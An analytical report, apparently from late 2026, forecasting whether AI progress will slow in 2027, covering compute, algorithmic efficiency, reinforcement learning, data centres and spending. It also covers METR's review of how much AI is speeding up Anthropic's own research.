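AI models improved during 2026 because developers trained them with more computing power, found better methods and data, expanded reinforcement learning, and let the models do more computation on each task. If any of these advances slows in 2027, simple extrapolations from 2026 will be too high. Forecasters can check some of these causes in advance, since most of the data centres that will train 2027's models already exist.

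### How compute and efficiency multiply

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it and keeps using the same amount has in effect tripled their compute. Researchers therefore multiply the two and call the product *effective compute*, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains.

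If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The table shows how this growth changes if either factor halves. The last column assumes that METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months at the current pace, and that every doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same proportion.

| Training compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
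|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 3.6 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 4.8 months |
| 5× | 1.5× | 7.5× | 4.8 months |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 3.75× | 7.4 months |

Halving one factor slows progress by about a quarter. If that happened in January 2027, a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would grow to about 480 hours by the end of 2027, compared with 870 hours at an unchanged pace. Halving both factors would return the doubling time to roughly seven months, as in METR's full record.

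Reinforcement learning uses part of the training compute, so it isn't a third factor here. *Inference*, the computation done when a model is used, is separate and can improve the model's results on a task without changing the model.

### Training compute, and the missing figures for 2026

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold each year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in computing power per dollar gives 5.2, close to the estimated fivefold growth in compute.

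Trends in training compute may not describe the past year, because developers of closed models have disclosed little about their training since early 2025. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Had the earlier trend continued, the record would have been five times higher by then. Developers may not have trained a model that large, or they may have done so without disclosing enough for outsiders to tell.

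Training compute may have grown unevenly over the past year. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Claude Mythos Preview came out later. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. He thinks Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring future progress forward without setting a pace the company could sustain. But Globaia reports that METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's overall speedup.

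Longer training runs may soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods to overtake one who started earlier. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months in about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips at once.

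### How fast efficiency is improving

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary far more. Ho collected estimates for pre-training that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and he warns that this guess might change from day to day.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, gives three estimates that look much closer together, at efficiency gains of roughly 3 to 4 times per year. One is an older Epoch AI figure for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the price of running open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Efficiency in running models is different from efficiency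 in training them, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

Studies of how quickly other developers catch up give much higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. But a developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast efficiency improves at the frontier.

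The sources of the efficiency gains are also unclear. A widely used estimate is that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period by removing them from small models. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other methods in the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as models get bigger. In these experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

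If efficiency gains depend on scale, the two factors in the table are not independent. A fall in the growth of training compute from 5 to 2.5 times a year might then reduce efficiency gains from 3 to 2 times a year, and the horizon would double about every 6 months rather than every 4.8. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions concern models 100,000 times larger.

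Better data is the other likely explanation. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had reached over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Ho thinks data explains recent progress better than scale does, since capabilities rose while training compute barely grew. Such progress could continue through a compute slowdown, but mostly on the tasks for which developers buy data.

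A forecast that starts from observed progress depends less on the disagreement over efficiency than the size of that disagreement suggests. The next table shows how the 3.6-month doubling time would change if growth in training compute halved, under different estimates of efficiency and assuming that efficiency gains didn't slow.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time if compute growth halves |
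|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 10²³ operations | 2.2× | 5.1 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.8 months |
| Ho | 10× | 4.4 months |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 4.3 to 4.1 months |

### The limit on reinforcement learning

RL gets harder to expand as its share of compute grows. If a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 10 for RL, expanding RL tenfold raises the total from 110 to 200, a factor of 1.8. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, a factor of 5.5, and the one after that raises it by a factor of 9.2. If total training compute grows 5 times a year, those three steps take about 4, 13 and 17 months.

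Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on the costs of AI progress, gave similar proportions in February 2026 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He estimated that compute for RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training. He expected a further tenfold increase to be affordable, because OpenAI had already used ten times as much compute on an earlier model, GPT-4.5.

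If developers had started from those proportions in February and put all their new compute into RL, the easy tenfold increase would have ended by summer. Yet GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was slightly above Epoch's trend. Developers may have expanded RL more slowly than that, or RL may matter less than its critics and admirers assume. Nobody outside the companies knows how they split their compute, so the 2026 results can't show which explanation is right.

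Ord also argues that RL gives poor returns. His main evidence is charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold (100 × 100) to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

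Jean-Stanislas Denain disputes Ord's figure in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Denain argues that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Denain also cites a study in which one RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the slope, which better methods can change. However, the study used far less compute than o1 and doesn't show that OpenAI achieved the same improvement.

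Whoever is right about the returns, a slowdown in RL would probably be most visible in code and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply.

### Data centres, chips and power for 2027

Epoch AI measures data centres in *H100-equivalents*, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and has the power of about 1.5 million H100s. The largest site at the end of 2025 had the power of 470,000. The next table lists other large sites with Epoch AI's June 2026 projections, based on satellite images, permits and company statements.

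| Site | Main user | H100-equivalents | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 820,000 | June 2026 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1.0 million | October 2026 |
| Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million | November 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 890,000 | February 2027 |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not known | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
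| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | January 2028 |

From August 2024 to June 2026, the capacity of the largest AI data center doubled every seven months. Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which several very large ones should bring the maximum capacity back to its earlier trend. Their opening dates could easily slip by months, and delays are more likely than early openings.

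A pause in record-breaking sites need not hold back training in early 2027. A site with a million H100-equivalents running at a third of its theoretical speed for 100 days would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 11 times as many as went into Grok 4. At the long-term growth rate of 5 times a year, training compute would also rise 11-fold in the 18 months after Grok 4's release. Several developers could therefore keep up with the trend if they devoted one such site to training a model. They might prefer to use it for experiments or to serve customers, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March analysis finding that final training runs account for a minority of research computing costs.

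The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will grow 2.7-fold in 2026, to about 53 million, and 2.6-fold in 2027, to about 137 million.

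Growth may have slowed a little further. Epoch AI cautions that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips begin. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google chips shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Memory is a tighter constraint than processors. According to Epoch AI, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two thirds of AI chips' component costs. If memory stays scarce, the same spending will buy fewer chips in 2027.

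Electricity looks less restrictive in the short run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more with each watt. In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch argued that power was less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people thought.

Leading developers can also increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began at 20% and kept quadrupling while the world kept tripling, they would have about 36% at the end of 2027. There is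 still room for that increase, and Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a competitor's older site in Memphis.

OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth. The company forecast that its data centres would have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, electrical power would multiply by 2.5 each year. If computing per watt also improved as fast as it has at the record sites, compute would multiply by about 3.6 each year.

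### Whether the money will last

Epoch AI estimated that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Since a dollar also buys 49% more computing power each year, they can add about 2.5 times as much new capacity as the year before (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales.

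Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to a June analysis listed by Epoch AI. They would then have to draw on reserves or raise outside money. According to an August case study of Anthropic, however, financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

AI companies' revenue has so far grown fast enough to support this view. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8 times a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Its reported compute spending had reached about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. Some of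 Anthropic's growth was a one-time gain from overtaking OpenAI.

OpenAI has argued that compute produces revenue, because stronger models attract customers whose payments fund the next round of compute. It showed that its compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubts this explanation because the effect of compute on revenue depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers, so he would expect a much messier relationship. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. If so, disappointing sales in 2027 would reduce the budget for later models even if more compute still made models better.

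Capital spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double each year. With spending at about $1 trillion in 2027, that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch doesn't expect compute growth to stop suddenly if spending growth slows, because the existing chips would remain and companies would keep adding new ones.

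### When a slowdown would reach the models

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installing chips took about three months after delivery, and later said it took weeks. Pre-training then lasts months, followed by reinforcement learning and safety tests. A site that opens in November 2027 therefore can't contribute much to a model that goes on sale in December. Spending decisions made in 2027 will mostly affect models from 2028 and later.

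This makes a shortage of compute an unlikely cause of slower progress in the first half of 2027, unless developers pause their training or need the chips to serve customers. In May, an Epoch analysis found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Todd reported that the rental price of AI chips had risen by 30% in four months, after historically falling by about 30% a year.

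Ord expected a slowdown at a similar time. In February he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" but only a little in 2026, because RL still had room to grow and a lot of new computing power was about to arrive. The steady progress of 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his prediction. He suggested that growing compute would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had before. When a commenter asked whether he meant a constant factor, he replied that the slowdown was hard to describe in detail and that new ways of using compute might appear.

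Ord's suggestion can still serve as a scenario. If compute contributed half as many doublings of effective compute as before while efficiency kept tripling every year, the time horizon would double every 5.1 months instead of 3.6. The horizon at the end of 2027 would then be about 440 hours if the slowdown reached new models in January, or about 620 hours if it reached them in July. The later date seems more plausible given the sites already open, and in that case the forecast for June 2027 would not change.

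### Does it matter if each task costs more?

Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's graph of task lengths leaves out the cost of the work. An agent that spends more on each attempt can complete longer tasks, but if its cost rises faster than the length of the tasks, progress on the graph will be worth less to customers. A developer can spread the one-off cost of training over all its users, but each use of the model adds an inference cost. Ord acknowledges that METR's limited cost data gave him only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

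Denain agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But he disagrees about how long the high cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model produces, to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

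*The Price of Progress* found a similar rate over a larger set of benchmarks, with the price of a given score falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but Denain himself considers it poor evidence because it didn't account for the much longer answers that reasoning models produce. Even the lower rates may overstate the progress of cheap models, because many are distilled from stronger ones and tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work.

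Both trends can hold because Ord describes the newest capabilities and Denain describes old ones. *The Price of Progress* also notes that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. A test that ignores cost may therefore show no slowdown in 2027 even if most customers can no longer afford the best results, as Ord points out.

An agent's rising cost matters less if a person would charge far more for the same work. Todd estimates that in spring 2026 an agent could do a one-hour coding task for $0.30, compared with about $30 for a person. The agent's cost could rise tenfold and still be only a tenth of the person's. The gap may be much smaller on the longest tasks, where agents run for days and often fail.

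The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI. This makes it easier to serve more customers, but prices may not fall while demand is growing even faster.

How fast prices fall determines how long a new capability takes to fit a fixed budget. Suppose that in June 2027 a new model can do a month-long software project for $10,000, but a customer will pay only $1,000. The price would reach $1,000 in June 2028 if prices fell tenfold a year, or in about November 2028 if they fell fivefold a year. A forecast for the end of 2027 would therefore count this capability if it allowed $10,000 per project, but not if it allowed $1,000.

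## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building the next model. If this produces a better model sooner, and that model helps more with the one after it, progress can speed up even when budgets and data centres grow no faster than before. *AI research acceleration* is the factor by which AI tools speed up the development of better AI. On 5 November 2026, METR published the best-informed estimate so far of this factor, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

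### A steeper line or a curve

The feedback could change a forecast in two ways. AI help might raise the pace once, so that an index that used to gain 15 points a year gains 30 and then keeps to that. On a graph, this is a steeper straight line. Or each improvement in the models might raise the pace further, which bends the line upwards. A simple rule of the second kind is

points per year = 15 + (points gained so far)

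The pace starts at 15, rises to 30 once the index has gained 15 points, and reaches 45 once it has gained 30. If the pace instead doubles with every 15 points gained, it still reaches 30 after the first 15 points, but it reaches 60 after 30 points.

| Points gained after | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 15 a year | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Constant 30 a year | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
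| Pace rises by 1 for every point gained | 9.7 | 25.8 | 52 | 96 |
| Pace doubles with every 15 points | 9.2 | 25.6 | infinite | infinite |

After a year, the two curves differ by a fifth of a point, and both are still below the steeper straight line. Five months later, one of the curves goes to infinity. No real index would do that, because a shortage of computing power or data, or the time that experiments take, would limit it first. But the first year's scores would not show which curve the index was on, because individual models' scores are uncertain by two or three points.

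The differences look larger when converted from index points to hours. As a rule of thumb, a gain of five index points doubles the 80% time horizon. A year at 15 points therefore multiplies the horizon by 8, a year at 30 points multiplies it by 64, and a year on either curve multiplies it by about 35.

Forecasters can easily count AI's help with research twice, because a trend fitted to 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave researchers that year. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast in 2026 and does the same in 2027, the extrapolated trend needs no adjustment. A forecaster has reason to predict faster progress than the trend only if the help grows in 2027, or if it grew so late in 2026 that the fitted trend barely reflects it.

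Experts disagree about what AI companies' use of AI means for the future of research. Some think it shows that fully automated research is coming, while others consider it a mundane extension of the software researchers have always used, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies warned in a letter that full automation was close. IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter and found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how much automation would speed up AI development.

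### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the resulting report at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn.)

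METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement, based on everything its staff had seen, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which covers noise in the scores but not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

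The evaluators had reasons to expect a smaller effect. METR explains in its summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. AI labour is an obvious candidate for that input.

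METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress, though the number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would supply 0.8 of the increase and the pace without it would be 1.2, so AI would speed up research by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, that factor would be about 1.2 if the pace rose to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it rose to 3. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so these factors measure the help added since then rather than the full difference between research with and without AI.

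It is hard to tell what caused Anthropic to speed up, but METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. AI fits the timing better. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up appears to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. She says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it lasted. One employee told METR that researchers had found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

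METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens the timing argument. If something else started the acceleration, its start date matches Claude's new abilities partly by coincidence. The case that AI is speeding up its own development then depends on 2026, when AI use kept growing, and on evidence that METR could not publish.

Even if AI is speeding up its own development, it is also unclear how much of the effect comes from using more computing power to run agents. A company that runs ten times as many agents may get more research done without any improvement in the model. This matters for 2027 because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on agents for as long as models might keep improving. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from the compute used to run agents.

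METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. For compute, the finding is consistent with the public record of data centres due to open in 2027.

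### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a few cases, Anthropic had not shared the information with METR at all.

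Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

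Outsiders can therefore check only some of METR's claims. They can test whether Anthropic's released models have improved faster since October 2025, but they can't test the unreleased models, reconstruct the 80% estimate, confirm that training compute wasn't responsible or examine the search for bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also reports that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to fit the evidence together, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

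METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the staff survey behind that conclusion for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

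Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, beyond which it plans stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development. In its August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing for its stock market launch that it has now crossed the threshold. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

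### How much of the bend is real

The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes. Anthropic joins its own results to Epoch's public data, but few tests connect the two, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public one. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the models before a particular model and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

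This ratio is sensitive to the last few models because the later line is fitted to few points. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic's estimates went as high as 4.28. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that Anthropic published with the model in September, gave at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than those two because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. All of these figures are estimates of the same bend from slightly different data, so the differences between them don't show that the pace fell and then rose.

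The tests behind the index change too. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, notes that Anthropic calculated the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that the scores of older models shifted slightly at the same time. To find out how much such choices matter, METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and without particular models. Nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the old pace.

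Three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Mowshowitz concedes that one can argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. A model that finishes training in October may not reach customers until the new year, so a graph that dated older models by release and newer ones by the end of training would exaggerate the acceleration.

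Ord has made the most serious criticism of the index result. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates progress at 1.4 times the old pace, rather than 1.9. At an old pace of 15 points a year, those rates give 21 and 28.5 points a year. A one-off jump of about 7.5 points, or half a year of progress at the old pace, would explain the difference.

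Anthropic's figures for the spring give Ord some support. They put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, only about one point above it. The autumn models are evidence against Ord's view. If Anthropic had made one jump and then returned to its old pace, adding later models to the fit would have lowered the ratio, but it rose from 1.7 to 1.9.

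Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers Ord differently. He points out that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair for anyone deciding whether to believe METR, but it doesn't give forecasters a second number to use.

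The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 matters more for 2027 than it did for 2026. Both readings end at the same score for Anthropic's models in autumn 2026, but over the next twelve months 1.4 implies a gain of 21 points and 1.9 implies 28.5. At five points per doubling, the forecast time horizon is nearly three times as long with the higher figure.

### Catching up, and the steadier public frontier

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. METR also lists an unusually slow pace before October 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. A slow earlier pace makes the ratio of the new pace to the old large even if the new pace is ordinary.

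Epoch AI's public index allows a rough check. In October 2024, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, a record for non-reasoning models. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set the overall record at 162.5. The gain was 28 points in just under 20 months, or 17 a year, only slightly faster than the frontier's 14 to 16. The two scores fit either a steady 17 points a year or the pattern METR found, with about 13 a year until October 2025 and 24 a year afterwards. In the second case, Anthropic would have fallen behind the frontier and then caught up, so its progress would have accelerated without any acceleration at the frontier.

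The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this more carefully using public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced.

On Epoch AI's index, the public frontier has risen at a nearly constant rate since reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet the frontier on OpenAI's own index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's long-run rate. No public evidence shows that the rate of progress has doubled outside Anthropic.

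Steady progress at the frontier doesn't prove that AI is speeding up research only slightly, because AI help could be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. Training compute may have grown more slowly, and each further improvement may take more research than the last. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast while other sources of progress weakened by a third, the index would rise at the same rate as before (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). Released models also trail internal ones, so the public index may not yet include gains that METR could see.

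These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should slow towards the frontier's now that it has caught up. If AI help was offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, the frontier should speed up once the large data centres of 2027 come into use. If the public index lags, some of the acceleration should appear in models released in the first half of 2027. Anyone who doubles the frontier's growth rate because of METR's study should be able to explain why a change that began in October 2025 still hadn't appeared at the public frontier eleven months later.

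METR's result also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a marking scheme can score. Rodriguez calls this the biggest caveat, since nobody has measured whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. METR also found that growth in the index sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. For example, Rodriguez reports that models' mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

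### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic also measures automation directly, by estimating how much of its AI research Claude leads, which Rodriguez describes as doing the work from start to finish with people supervising. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated this series and found that Claude would be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of the year. A straight line from 1% to 26% gives a similar result, with 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December. The log-odds method used for benchmark scores gives 92% by February 2027, which is hard to believe and mostly reflects how unstable log-odds are near zero. If the true starting value was 0.2% rather than 1%, that forecast would be even higher, although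 the two values are indistinguishable in practice.

Suppose a share s of the researchers' work is automated so completely that it takes them no time, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by

1 / (1 − s)

which is 1.35 times at 26%, 3.1 times at 68% and 14 times at 93%. Most of the gain comes at the end, so an error of a few percentage points near full automation changes the forecast more than all the progress up to August 2026 did. Whether the last tasks are the hardest is therefore the main question. They may well be, since OpenAI's agents succeed much less often at building research infrastructure than at monitoring training runs.

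If AI leads 26% of the work, the formula gives less than the 1.7 implied by METR's estimates. The two figures are compatible if AI also helps people do the 74% they still lead about a quarter faster. This roughly matches what METR heard from Anthropic's staff, which was that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

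Employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. If the whole research effort had become 12 times as productive, it would be hard to explain why the index rose only twice as fast.

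### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic's code counts allow an estimate of the effect that doesn't rely on opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled a typical Anthropic researcher's output, though he stresses that others at METR disagree.

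Economists often describe work that combines two activities with a formula like this one:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the share of time that coding takes. If agents make coding faster and people keep dividing their time as before, code rises eightfold, other work stays the same and total output rises by 8^a. With a at one half, that is 2.8 times. The next table shows what happens if coding was a smaller part of the job, or if the additional code is worth less.

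| Useful code, compared with before | Coding was half the job | Coding was a quarter of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write four lines where a person would have written one, the values in the top row become those in the bottom row.

The stricter possibility is that code is useless without a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the result. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then at most double their output, even if coding became instant, because the other work would fill their whole day. They could also use at most twice as much code. Anthropic merged eight times as much, which seems to rule this out. But a commenter on Kwa's post notes that this argument assumes no code is wasted, and when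 code takes almost no effort to write, people will write some that they don't need. Another reader described trying many more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

A researcher's output is also only one input to progress, since most ideas need experiments, which need chips. If labour and experimental compute mattered equally in the same kind of formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, the square root of 2.8. METR's estimates imply the same figure. The exponents are guesses, so the match shows only that eight times the code, an unconvincing survey answer of 12 and an index that rises about twice as fast could all come from the same company.

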